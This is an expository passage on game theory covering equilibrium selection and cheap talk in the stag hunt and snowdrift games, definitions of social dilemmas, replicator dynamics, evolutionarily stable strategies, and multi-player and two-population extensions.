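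A deeper problem with payoff dominance is that it can select a different equilibrium even when the players' incentives stay the same. Suppose each hunter loses 2 whenever the *other* one hunts deer. R falls from 4 to 2 and T from 3 to 1, while S and P stay at 0 and 3. Neither hunter can avoid the loss by acting differently, so greed, fear and every best reply are unchanged. Yet both hunters now prefer the equilibrium where they hunt hare, so payoff dominance selects that one. The criterion therefore depends on amounts that give a player no direct reason to choose one action over the other. Its defenders can reasonably answer that these amounts still help a player judge what the partner will expect. But payoff dominance then becomes a theory about expectations, and a player who doubts the partner's expectations can doubt its conclusion.

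Risk dominance has its own weakness, since it assumes that the partner is equally likely to hunt deer or hare. A hunter who knows that the partner would also prefer a deer has some evidence about the partner, which this assumption leaves out. The assumption is also wrong when both players follow the criterion, because each is then certain to hunt hare. The calculation is better understood as a measure of how much doubt about the partner each equilibrium can tolerate. Hunting deer remains the best choice until the chance of desertion passes 1/4, and hunting hare remains best until the chance that the partner hunts deer passes 3/4.

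Harsanyi eventually changed his mind. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes him as writing in 1993 that he would use risk dominance alone. An argument about promises by the game theorist Robert Aumann persuaded him.

In the snowdrift game, neither criterion selects one pure equilibrium over the other. Neither equilibrium is better for both drivers, and the products of their losses are equal, because the two equilibria differ only in who shovels.

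### Can a promise help?

Talking before the hunt may not help two hunters coordinate on deer, even if both prefer that equilibrium. Aumann argued this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) for cheap talk, which is communication that binds nobody and does not directly affect payoffs. His example is a stag hunt with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, so a hare hunter does slightly better if the other player hunts deer than if the other also hunts hare.

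Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt deer. If Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt deer too, and then Artemis does best to keep her word. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt hare, she still wants Calliope to hunt deer, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7, so she makes the same announcement. The message is therefore not self-signalling, their term for a message that the speaker wants others to believe only if it is true. Calliope learns nothing from the announcement because Artemis would make it either way, and on Aumann's view Calliope should ignore it.

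The argument depends on T being larger than P. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, point out that it does not apply if the safe action gives the same payoff whatever the partner does. In the running example a hare is always worth 3, so someone who plans to hunt hare has no reason to mislead the other hunter. The argument does apply to every stag hunt created by adding a shared reward to a prisoner's dilemma, because T is larger than P in the dilemma and the reward changes neither. It also applies to the repeated dilemma, where Always Defect scores 7 against Trigger and 5 against itself. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that each restrict output for as long as the other does. The proposer would like its rival to accept even if the proposer plans to cheat.

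Joseph Farrell had already replied to Aumann in 1988 that the order of the speaker's decisions matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling if Artemis decides what to hunt before she decides what to say. He thought matters were much less clear if she speaks first, because she then considers the effect of her words on Calliope when deciding what to hunt.

Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, formalize this reply. They assume that a listener believes a speaker whenever there is a set of possible messages that the speaker could use truthfully. In the version where Artemis speaks before she moves, both "I will hunt deer" and "I will hunt hare" meet this condition. Calliope hunts whichever animal she believes Artemis will hunt, and Artemis then does best by doing what she said. Artemis can therefore choose between the two equilibria, and she chooses deer. In the other version,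 Artemis has already moved in secret. Whatever she did, she wants Calliope to hunt deer, so her report carries no information.

The model shows that believing a promise can be consistent with both players' interests. It cannot show that Calliope must believe it, because the willingness to believe is an assumption. There is always another equilibrium, as Farrell and Rabin explain, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker might as well babble. They find that equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, and although they see the force of Aumann's argument, they suspect that talk would do a good deal to bring the hunters together. Harsanyi and Selten were more doubtful. In a passage that Clark and colleagues quote, they wrote that free communication may not help by itself, and that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential has to build it into the definition of rationality.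 (Clark and colleagues and Charness both tested Aumann's argument on people, with results that belong with the other experiments.)

Talk runs into a different problem in the snowdrift game. Each driver wants the other to shovel, whatever he plans to do himself, so each has reason to announce that he is staying in the car. If only one driver announced this, the other would shovel, but if both do, they still haven't settled who will. Farrell and Rabin describe the same kind of clash in the battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. They cite a result by Rabin that, after enough rounds of talk, a player can expect at least his payoff in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In the snowdrift game this guarantees a driver only 2, less than the 8/3 he can expect from the mixed equilibrium without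 talking.

### What the drivers lose without a plan

If the drivers have no way to decide who shovels, they are left with the mixed equilibrium, in which each shovels with probability 2/3. So both shovel with probability 4/9, exactly one does with probability 4/9, and neither does with probability 1/9.

In the standard snowdrift and hawk-dove games, T − R = R − S, so T + S = 2R. The pair's total is therefore the same whether one driver clears the road or both do, and the entire loss comes from the cases where neither does. With the running payoffs, each driver loses 3 in one case out of nine, which lowers the average from 3 to 8/3.

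The drivers can avoid the loss by tossing a coin and agreeing that one shovels on heads and the other on tails. The driver who loses the toss expects the other to stay in the car, so he does better to shovel and get 2 than to refuse and get 0. The winner gets 4 and has no reason to help. Each driver averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as if both always shovelled.

Such an arrangement is an example of a correlated equilibrium, another of Aumann's ideas. Each player gets a suggested action from a mediator or an outside event, and does best to follow it if the other player does the same. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies this to people who have to maintain something they share. In its version of chicken, the free-rider gets 10 and the person who does the work gets 6. Tossing a coin to decide who works gives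 each player 8 on average, compared with 7.33 in the mixed equilibrium. These payoffs are the ones from the running snowdrift example, doubled and raised by 2, and mutual defection again occurs one time in nine in the mixed equilibrium.

Farrell and Rabin suggest that the players could replace the coin by each calling out "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They would play one equilibrium if the calls match and the other if they differ. As long as one player calls at random, the other cannot influence the odds. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people talking informally would arrive at a scheme like this, because each is more likely to argue for the outcome he prefers.

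A convention about roles works without communication. Suppose one of two animals contesting a territory already occupies it, and both follow the rule that the owner fights and the intruder gives way. An intruder that fought would get (V − C)/2 on average, which is negative, so it does better to retreat and get 0. The owner gets the whole prize by standing firm, because the intruder retreats. In the hawk-dove example with V = 2 and C = 6, an animal that is the owner half the time averages 1, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and neither animal is injured. Maynard Smith later called this strategy "bourgeois".

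A rule that owners always surrender to intruders would also be an equilibrium and would prevent just as many fights, because the payoffs do not favour owners over intruders. Either rule works as long as both animals can tell which of them is the owner and both follow the same rule. How fair the outcome is depends on how the roles are distributed. If owners always keep their territory, an animal that never owns one gets 0 every time, although it still has no reason to break the convention.

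### Why hunters need assurance instead

A coin toss would not help the stag hunters, because they have no conflict for it to settle. If they used it to choose between deer and hare, they would average 3.5, when they could get 4 by always hunting deer. Each hunter needs to be more than 3/4 sure that the other will hunt deer. A deposit that a deserter forfeits or the sight of the other hunter already at his post, for example, could give him that confidence.

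Letting one player move first, in full view of the other, solves the coordination problem in both games. In the stag hunt, the first hunter goes after the deer, the second sees this and joins him, and both get 4. In the snowdrift game, the first driver stays in the car, and the second has to shovel. A hunter therefore benefits from visibly committing to cooperate, while a driver benefits from visibly committing not to.

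Conventions also differ in value between the two games. In the snowdrift game, almost any rule that assigns the roles is better than none. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid convention may serve people better than talk when their interests conflict and nobody is in charge, but they prefer talk when interests agree. They imagine two colleagues who want to eat together and know three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. If custom makes the station the obvious meeting place, each gets a payoff of 1, but a short conversation would get them 3 each. In the stag hunt, a custom of hunting hare keeps players from the better outcome in the same way, because nobody gains by breaking it alone.

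Skyrms compares reforming a society's social contract to getting a population of hare hunters to hunt stag. Keeping to the status quo involves no risk, while working for a better arrangement is wasted effort unless others do the same. Hare hunters would have to change their beliefs about each other before it made sense to switch, and Skyrms observes that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how that might happen.

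### When sharing the work is not the best outcome

Snowdrift games outside the standard formulas need not satisfy T + S = 2R. If 2R is larger than T + S, two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. For example, a reward of 2 turns the 5-3-1-0 dilemma into a snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 4, S = 2 and P = 1. Tossing a coin to decide who defects then yields each player an average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 of the mixed equilibrium but less than the 4 of mutual cooperation.

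A mediator who speaks to each player privately can do a little better than a public coin toss. Suppose he picks one of three plans with equal probability: both players cooperate, only the first does, or only the second does. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so defecting is his best choice. A player told to cooperate knows only that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Either action then earns him 3 on average, so he has no reason to disobey. Each player's average payoff is (4 + 2 + 5)/3, or about 3.67. A public coin toss could not achieve this, because a player who knew that the other was going to cooperate would defect.

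If 2R is less than T + S, full cooperation is not the best outcome for the pair. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses snowdrift games with T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0 and varies R from 1 to 5, so every game with R below 3 meets this condition. When R is 2, two cooperators get 4 in total, but a cooperator and a defector get 6. The Mouse and Hawk scores in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation also meet it, since two Mice get 58 points in total and a Mouse and a Hawk get 99.5. The table compares three snowdrift games.

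| Payoffs T, R, S, P | x* | Average at x* | Coin toss | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 2, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 |

In the last game, players who toss a coin to decide which of them cooperates do better than players who always cooperate. Without a coin, if both cooperate with the same probability x, their average payoff is 2x² + 6x(1 − x). This peaks at 2.25 when x = 3/4, which is three times the equilibrium probability of 1/4.

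*Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) points out that players in every snowdrift game cooperate too little at the equilibrium x*. At x*, a player neither gains nor loses by cooperating slightly more often, but the partner gains because R > S and T > P. A small increase in cooperation by both players therefore raises the average payoff, even in games where that average peaks below full cooperation.

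### Are these games social dilemmas?

Researchers disagree about whether the stag hunt and the snowdrift game count as social dilemmas. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), reserved the term for situations in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition excludes both games, since neither has a dominant action. Some authors keep Dawes's distinction but use milder labels. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls the prisoner's dilemma a strict social dilemma and chicken and the stag hunt partial ones, because players in those two games do not always do worse by cooperating.

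Under the broader criterion that the sociologist Peter Kollock gave in 1998, a social dilemma has "at least one deficient equilibrium", meaning one that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. The stag hunt qualifies because of the equilibrium where both hunt hare. The snowdrift game qualifies only if we count the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver averages 8/3 although both could get 3. In either pure equilibrium, the driver who stays in the car gets his highest payoff, so no other outcome is better for both.

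Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) call a game a social dilemma if some other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off than the outcome theory predicts for rational players. Whether the stag hunt qualifies therefore depends on the disputed question of how to select between its equilibria. Theorists who use payoff dominance predict that both players will hunt stag and see no dilemma, while those who use risk dominance predict that both will hunt hare and do see one.

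Peña and Nöldeke avoid choosing a single solution. They define a social dilemma as a game with at least one evolutionarily stable strategy (one that no rare alternative can invade once everybody uses it) that differs from the social optimum. The optimum is the probability of cooperating that gives the highest average payoff if everyone adopts it. In the stag hunt, never cooperating is stable, although always cooperating would be best. In the snowdrift game, the only stable strategy is x*, which is always below the optimum. For a *cooperative* dilemma, they also require that mutual cooperation give a higher payoff than mutual defection and that cooperating benefit the partner. Of the 24 ways to rank four different payoffs, only the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt meet all these conditions.

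In an earlier version of the paper, Peña and Nöldeke compare this definition with looser ones. One by Hauert and colleagues includes the ranking R > T > S > P, where there is neither greed nor fear and the only stable strategy is the optimum. One by Martin Nowak includes eight of the 24 rankings. The narrower definition is easier to defend, because in all three of its games individual incentives can leave people worse off than they need to be. But it assumes that the players cannot tell their roles apart. Two drivers who use a coin toss or a convention to decide who shovels can avoid the inefficient equilibrium, and in the standard snowdrift game their combined payoff is then as high as if both had cooperated.

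Other definitions, like the one by Ale and colleagues, require 2R to exceed T + S. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires this, and also that R exceed both P and S and that either greed or fear be present. Every stag hunt meets the 2R condition, because R is its highest payoff. The standard snowdrift and hawk-dove games fail it, because 2R equals T + S. Excluding them is awkward, since the definition explicitly allows games with greed alone. Requiring 2R to be at least T + S would include them, but it would still exclude games where 2R is smaller, even though players in those games also cooperate less than would be best for them.

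Whether each game counts as a social dilemma depends on how a bad outcome is defined. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), a study of two agents who each either stay or explore, distinguishes three grades of social dilemma. The strictest requires some Nash equilibrium to be collectively worse than another stable equilibrium. The stag hunt qualifies, because the players get a total of 6 when both hunt hare and 8 when both hunt deer. The two pure equilibria of the snowdrift game have the same total, so they alone do not make it a dilemma. Measuring welfare by the worse-off player's payoff can reverse this classification. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* excludes games in which cooperating may reduce welfare. A hunter who switches to deer while the other hunts hare lowers the worse-off player's payoff from 3 to 0, whereas a driver who starts to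 shovel while the other sits idle raises it from 0 to 2.

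## What evolution does in a large mixed population

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two players with a large population whose members each follow a fixed strategy and meet at random. Strategies that earn more become more common. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that a strategy can spread through inheritance, learning, copying or infection, so the same mathematics applies to both genes and habits. Members don't have to guess what a partner will do. The initial share of cooperators matters, as does whether that share then rises or falls.

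### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators. Taylor and Jonker (1978) proposed that a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If cooperators earn f_C and defectors f_D, the average is x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. Cooperators exceed it by (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), so their share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either strategy is rare, and the sign of f_C − f_D determines its direction.

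Members of the population meet a cooperator with probability x. In the stag hunt example, deer hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters always earn 3, so the advantage of cooperating is 4x − 3. In the snowdrift game, drivers who shovel earn 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x and drivers who stay in the car earn 4x, so the advantage is 2 − 3x. The advantage is zero at the mixed equilibria found earlier, x = 3/4 in the stag hunt and x = 2/3 in the snowdrift game. As the number of cooperators grows, the advantage of cooperating increases in the stag hunt and decreases in the snowdrift game.

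Biologists call these patterns positive and negative frequency dependence. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) gives everyday examples of both. Cutting a queue provokes anger where it is rare, but where it is common it can become the normal way of taking turns. A new product, by contrast, may sell well mainly because few others are like it.

| Cooperators at the start | Stag hunt: deer and hare hunters earn | Cooperators in the end | Snowdrift: shovellers and idlers earn | Cooperators in the end |
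|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 and 3 | none | 2.1 and 0.4 | 2/3 |
| 50% | 2 and 3 | none | 2.5 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 70% | 2.8 and 3 | none | 2.7 and 2.8 | 2/3 |
| 80% | 3.2 and 3 | all | 2.8 and 3.2 | 2/3 |

The stag hunt is bistable, meaning it has two stable outcomes and the initial mix of strategies determines which one the population reaches. In the snowdrift game, every population that starts with both cooperators and defectors ends up with the same mix of them.

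A population near the stag hunt's barrier at 3/4 changes slowly at first. If we measure time so that the share of a strategy earning 1 more than the average multiplies by about 2.7 per unit, a population that starts with 80% deer hunters needs about 5 units to reach 99%, and one that starts with 76% needs about 7.

Evolution can also lower a population's average payoff. When everyone shovels, each driver earns 3, but once a few idlers appear, they spread until the average falls to 8/3. In the stag hunt, a population that starts with 70% deer hunters first earns 2.86 on average. As hare hunting spreads, the average drops to about 2.44, then recovers to 3 when no deer hunters are left to waste their effort. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, mention a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher that the average fitness of a population never falls. The theorem assumes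 that a type's fitness does not depend on how common the types are, which is false in both games.

*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) shows that very rare cooperators grow at the rate S − P and very rare defectors at the rate T − R. Greed therefore lets defectors invade a population of cooperators, while fear keeps cooperators from invading a population of defectors. From any mixed start, defection takes over in a prisoner's dilemma, where both greed and fear are present, and cooperation takes over in a harmony game, where neither is.

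### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In 1972, John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that rare alternatives cannot invade, and credited the idea to George Price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* quote him as explaining that Price was "better at having ideas than at publishing them."

A stable strategy must satisfy two conditions. Rare invaders mostly meet residents, so no invader may earn more against a resident than residents earn against each other. If an invader earns exactly the same, the occasional meetings with invaders determine which strategy does better, so a resident must earn more against an invader than invaders earn against each other.

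In the stag hunt, always hunting deer and always hunting hare both pass the first test, because each is the only best reply to itself. The mixed strategy, which hunts deer with probability 3/4, fails the second test. Every strategy earns 3 against the mixed strategy, but the mixed strategy earns only 3.75 against a hunter who always chooses deer, while two such hunters earn 4 each.

In the snowdrift game neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone idler does better than the shovellers around it and a lone shoveller does better than the idlers around it. Shovelling with probability 2/3 is stable. Every strategy earns the same against this mixed strategy, so it is stable if it earns more against any invader than the invader earns against itself. It earns 3.33 against a driver who always shovels, compared with 3 for a second such driver, and 1.33 against a driver who never does, compared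 with 0. In general, against an invader who shovels with probability q, it earns 3(q − 2/3)² more than the invader earns against itself, which is positive for every q other than 2/3.

A population can reach this state even if no driver randomises. Roca and colleagues explain that Maynard Smith reinterpreted the probabilities of a mixed strategy as shares of a population. Here, that means two thirds of the drivers always shovel and one third never do. If drivers with different probabilities of shovelling compete, a result that Hofbauer and Sigmund cite implies that the average probability settles at 2/3, but the result does not determine each driver's own probability.

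In hawk-dove, the stable share of hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of an injury. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) notes that when C is much larger than V, most animals play dove, which explains the restrained fighting that had puzzled Maynard Smith and Price. But some hawks always remain, because a rare hawk nearly always meets a dove and wins.

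### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

The basin of attraction of a stable outcome is the set of starting points that lead to it. In the stag hunt, the basin of hare hunting is every share of deer hunters below 3/4, and the basin of deer hunting is every share above 3/4. A population of deer hunters therefore recovers from an influx of hare hunters if the newcomers make up less than 1/4 of the resulting population. Deer hunters can take over a population of hare hunters only if they make up more than 3/4 of the population after they arrive. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable, but hare hunting withstands a much larger invasion.

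With two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin. The risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. These expected payoffs equal the average payoffs in a population split evenly between the two actions. If hunting hare has the higher average payoff at x = 1/2, the population moves towards hare from there, so the barrier must lie above 1/2 and hare has the larger basin.

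Payoff dominance does not affect how the population evolves. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that adding a constant to every payoff in one column of the payoff table leaves the replicator equation unchanged. If each player, whatever they hunt, loses 2 whenever the other hunts deer, payoff dominance switches from deer to hare, but the barrier stays at 3/4 and every population follows the same path as before.

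The basins do not show how often real populations end up hunting hare. That would be three times in four if all starting shares were equally likely, but a population descended from hare hunters starts near zero. The equation also contains nothing that could move a population out of one basin and into the other. (Chance and local interaction can do so, as a later section explains.)

### How much depends on the equation

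Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, no mutation, and an equal chance of meeting anyone. The equation's exact form matters less than these assumptions. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the same equation follows if people occasionally compare themselves with a random other person and copy anyone who earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. They also consider a population in which a few people at a time switch to the best reply. With two strategies, this changes only details of the dynamics. One important difference is that best repliers can revive a strategy that has died out, while imitators can't because nobody is left to copy.

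Taylor and Jonker found that an evolutionarily stable strategy is not always dynamically stable when generations are separate, because the population can overshoot. In an extreme case, if all drivers in the snowdrift game switched at once to whichever choice had just given the higher payoff, they would alternate between everyone shovelling and nobody shovelling, and never settle at 2/3.

*Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024) adds time delays that can differ between strategies. In the stag hunt, a long enough delay for cooperators makes full cooperation unstable, but in the standard version of the game, no delay makes full defection unstable.

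### Why the mixed equilibrium falls as the reward rises

These dynamics explain why the mixed equilibrium of the 5-4-3-0 dilemma falls as the shared reward ρ rises from 2 to 3. In that range it is

x* = (3 − ρ)/(2 − ρ/2).

Cuesta and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is unstable under the replicator equation, so no population stays there. It is the threshold that the share of cooperators must pass for cooperation to spread, and a larger reward lowers it. The fall therefore does not mean that paying people more to cooperate makes them cooperate less, a reading that Cuesta and colleagues call counterintuitive.

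In the 5-3-1-0 dilemma, where the reward creates a snowdrift game, the mixed equilibrium is

x* = (ρ − 1)/(1 + ρ/2).

In Snowdrift, the share of cooperators at the mixed equilibrium rises with the reward. Because this equilibrium is stable, it predicts the share the population will reach. The table shows both games at several rewards. "Few" and "nearly all" describe the starting share of cooperators.

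| Reward ρ | 5-3-1-0: final share, from any mixed start | 5-4-3-0: barrier | 5-4-3-0: final share, from few | 5-4-3-0: final share, from nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | no barrier | 0% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 57% | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.8 | 75% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 91% | no barrier | 100% | 100% |

At a reward of 2.5, both dilemmas have a mixed equilibrium in which 2/3 of the population cooperates. If 60% cooperate at the start, the share of cooperators rises to 2/3 in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma but falls to zero in the 5-4-3-0 dilemma.

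### Raising a reward and taking it away

Suppose a sponsor slowly raises the reward in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma, giving the population time to settle at each level. Cooperation does not spread until the reward exceeds 1. The share of cooperators then rises from 0 to 50% at a reward of 2, 80% at 3 and 100% at 4, so each unit adds less than the one before. If the sponsor lowers the reward again, cooperation falls along the same curve, returning to 50% at a reward of 2. This assumes that a few people of each type are always around, perhaps because someone occasionally experiments, since the replicator equation cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared.

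In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, by contrast, a rare cooperator in a population of defectors earns less than the defectors at any reward below 3, so the sponsor can raise the reward from 0 to 2.9 without any lasting change. Once the reward passes 3, a rare cooperator earns more than the defectors, and cooperation spreads to the whole population.

If the sponsor now lowers the reward to 2.5, everyone continues to cooperate, because the game is a stag hunt and the population is already past the barrier. Cooperation survives until the reward drops below 2. Defecting against a cooperator then gives a higher payoff than cooperating again, and defectors take over.

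With a reward between 2 and 3, the population therefore cooperates fully or not at all, depending on whether the reward has fallen from above 3 or risen from below 2. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Cuesta and colleagues describe it for groups of three or more, where the thresholds differ, and conclude that a sponsor may need a very large reward to establish cooperation but can reduce the reward considerably afterwards. With two players, cooperation starts when the reward rises to P − S and ends when it falls to 2(T − R). The sponsor can therefore reduce the reward most when greed is weak compared with fear.

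A smaller reward makes cooperation easier to disrupt. With a reward of 2.5, the population recovers from any disturbance that leaves fewer than a third of its members defecting. With a reward of 2.1, it recovers only if close to 95% of members still cooperate, so a temporary influx of 6% defectors is enough to destroy cooperation.

Brief interruptions in payment do less harm. Suppose the reward is 2.5, 99% of the population cooperates, and the payments stop. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again and defectors spread, but they take about 3.3 units of time to reach a third of the population. If the sponsor resumes payment before then, cooperation recovers without a larger reward. After that, the sponsor has to offer more than 2.5 to reverse the decline.

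Without a reward, both dilemmas are prisoner's dilemmas, so the effect does not last once the reward is removed entirely. A temporary incentive can have a permanent effect only if full cooperation is already an equilibrium without it, as it is in the running stag hunt. There, a shared reward above 3 would let deer hunters spread from small numbers, and the sponsor could stop paying once they exceeded 3/4 of the population. In the running snowdrift game, a temporary reward would raise the share of shovellers, but the share would return to 2/3 after the reward ended.

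A sponsor can also use persuasion, as well as money, to get a population past a barrier. In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, a reward of 8/3 puts the barrier at 1/2, so a sponsor who can persuade half the population to start cooperating at the same time needs a reward of just over 8/3. On the snowdrift path, the same campaign would have no lasting effect, because the final share of cooperators does not depend on the starting share.

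### Two populations that meet only each other

So far everyone has belonged to one population. But some games are played between two populations, as when buyers bargain only with sellers. Let x be the share of cooperators in the first population and y the share in the second. In the snowdrift game, the advantage of cooperating is 2 − 3y for the first population and 2 − 3x for the second.

Two thirds of each population could still cooperate, but this state is no longer stable. If 70% of the first population and 60% of the second shovel at the start, shovelling has an advantage of 0.2 in the first and a disadvantage of 0.1 in the second. The share of shovellers then rises in the first population and falls in the second, until everyone in the first shovels and nobody in the second does.

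In a single population, a rise in cooperation reduces the payoff advantage of cooperating and so corrects itself. With two populations, a rise in cooperation in the first makes shovelling less worthwhile in the second. Cooperation in the second then falls, which makes shovelling more worthwhile in the first. Close to the mixed state, the difference between the two populations' shares of cooperators grows at a rate of 2/3, while the average of the two shares returns to 2/3 at the same rate.

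*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) shows that under the replicator equation, whichever of the two populations starts with more hawks becomes all hawks. For the drivers, the population that starts out more cooperative ends up doing all the work, however small the initial difference. Its members get 2 each, less than in the mixed state, while members of the idle population get 4.

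The two populations can also be two roles that the same individuals take in turn, such as owner and intruder. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) note in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that this leads to essentially the same results, and that Maynard Smith's "bourgeois" rule is one possible outcome. A convention for who does the work can therefore arise without anyone proposing it, if players can tell the roles apart.

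Many real groups deal with both insiders and outsiders. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) vary the share of meetings that take place with the other population, assuming that players act the same way in both kinds of meeting. The mixed state remains stable until that share reaches one half. For the running snowdrift game, their formula gives complete specialisation above two thirds, with everyone in one population shovelling and no one in the other. Between one half and two thirds, everyone in one population shovels and the other population is divided. For example, if 60% of meetings are with the other population, one sixth of the divided population shovels.

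Specialisation also depends on how well people know what the other population does. Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that specialisation describes house sales, where buyers and sellers often split the gains fairly evenly and bargaining often fails. In their model, newcomers look at only a few past encounters. Suppose nearly all buyers insist on their price and nearly all sellers give way. A new seller who observes a single buyer, and happens to see one of the few who give way, will conclude that insisting is the better choice. If enough newcomers make this mistake, both populations can drift away from specialisation and settle in a mixed state. This requires that many newcomers take small samples, that some take larger ones, and that the payoffs clearly favour one action against an opponent equally likely to choose either.

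Splitting the population makes less difference to the stag hunt. The advantage of hunting deer becomes 4y − 3 in the first population and 4x − 3 in the second, so deer hunting spreads in each population when more than 3/4 of the other hunt deer. The only stable outcomes are that everyone hunts deer or everyone hunts hare. Deer hunting can take over even if one population starts below 3/4, provided the other starts far enough above it. If 90% of the first population hunt deer at the start, deer hunting takes over in both as long as more than about 54% of the second do.

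## Groups of three or more players

A game between two players with two actions can have a barrier, as in the stag hunt, or a stable mixture, as in the snowdrift game, but not both. In a single large population where a share x cooperates, the payoff advantage of cooperating is (1 − x)(S − P) − x(T − R). This is linear in x, so it can cross zero only once. The line slopes down in the snowdrift game, where the crossing point is a stable mixture, and up in the stag hunt, where it is a barrier.

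In a group of n people, the gain from cooperating depends on how many of the other n − 1 cooperate, so there are n possible gains instead of two. When groups form at random, the average advantage of cooperating weights each gain by the probability of that number of cooperators. With three players, the graph of this average against the share of cooperators in the population can be a parabola, which may cross zero twice.

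Peña and Nöldeke list the n gains from cooperating in order, from no other cooperators to n − 1, and count the sign changes. The curve crosses zero that many times, or fewer by an even number. They define a multi-player snowdrift game as one where a player gains by cooperating when few others cooperate, but no longer gains once enough do. In a multi-player stag hunt, a player gains by cooperating only once enough others cooperate. Each game has one sign change, so its stable outcomes are like those of the two-player version, however large the group is.

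The average advantage of contributing can still be a straight line in larger groups. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, study groups whose members can each pay into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor that changes in equal steps with the number of contributors, and everyone gets an equal share of the result. Suppose five people can each pay 1. If the factor rises from 2 for a lone contributor to 6 for five, a contributor gets back 0.4 from their own contribution when nobody else contributes, 0.8 when one other person does, then 1.2, 1.6 and 2. A player therefore gains by contributing only if at least two others do, as in a stag hunt. If the factor instead falls from 8 to 4, the returns are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the game is of the snowdrift type. The returns change in equal steps in both cases, so the average advantage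 is a straight line. It crosses zero at x = 3/8, which is a barrier in the stag hunt and a stable mixture in the snowdrift game.

### Sharing a reward among more people

A lone cooperator keeps the whole of a shared reward, two get half each and three get a third each, so each additional cooperator reduces the share by less than the one before. In the n-player game of Cuesta and colleagues, each member plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other member, choosing one action for all of them, and the sponsor divides ρ equally among the group's cooperators. If j others cooperate, a member who cooperates gets ρ/(j + 1) from the sponsor but loses j(T − R) + (n − 1 − j)(P − S) in the dilemmas compared with defecting.

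When fear is stronger than greed, the loss from cooperating shrinks by the same amount with each additional cooperator. A cooperator's share of the reward, however, drops sharply at first and then hardly changes. The advantage of cooperating can therefore fall and then recover as more people cooperate.

Full defection stops being an equilibrium when the reward ρ exceeds (n − 1)(P − S), and full cooperation becomes one when ρ reaches n(n − 1)(T − R). In terms of δ, the defection threshold is 1/(nζ) and the cooperation threshold is 1. For a given n, the defection ratio ζ therefore determines which threshold the reward reaches first as it grows.

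| Defection ratio | Stable outcomes as the reward grows |
|---|---|
| ζ ≥ 1/2 | Full defection up to δ = 1/(nζ), then a mixture that rises smoothly to full cooperation at δ = 1 |
| 1/n ≤ ζ < 1/2 | Full defection up to 1/(nζ), then a mixture; from δ = 1 to a critical value δ_c, either a mixture or full cooperation; above δ_c, full cooperation |
| ζ < 1/n | Full defection up to δ = 1; then either full defection or full cooperation up to 1/(nζ); then either a mixture or full cooperation up to δ_c; above δ_c, full cooperation |

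With two players the middle row is empty, and the stage with both a mixture and a barrier never occurs.

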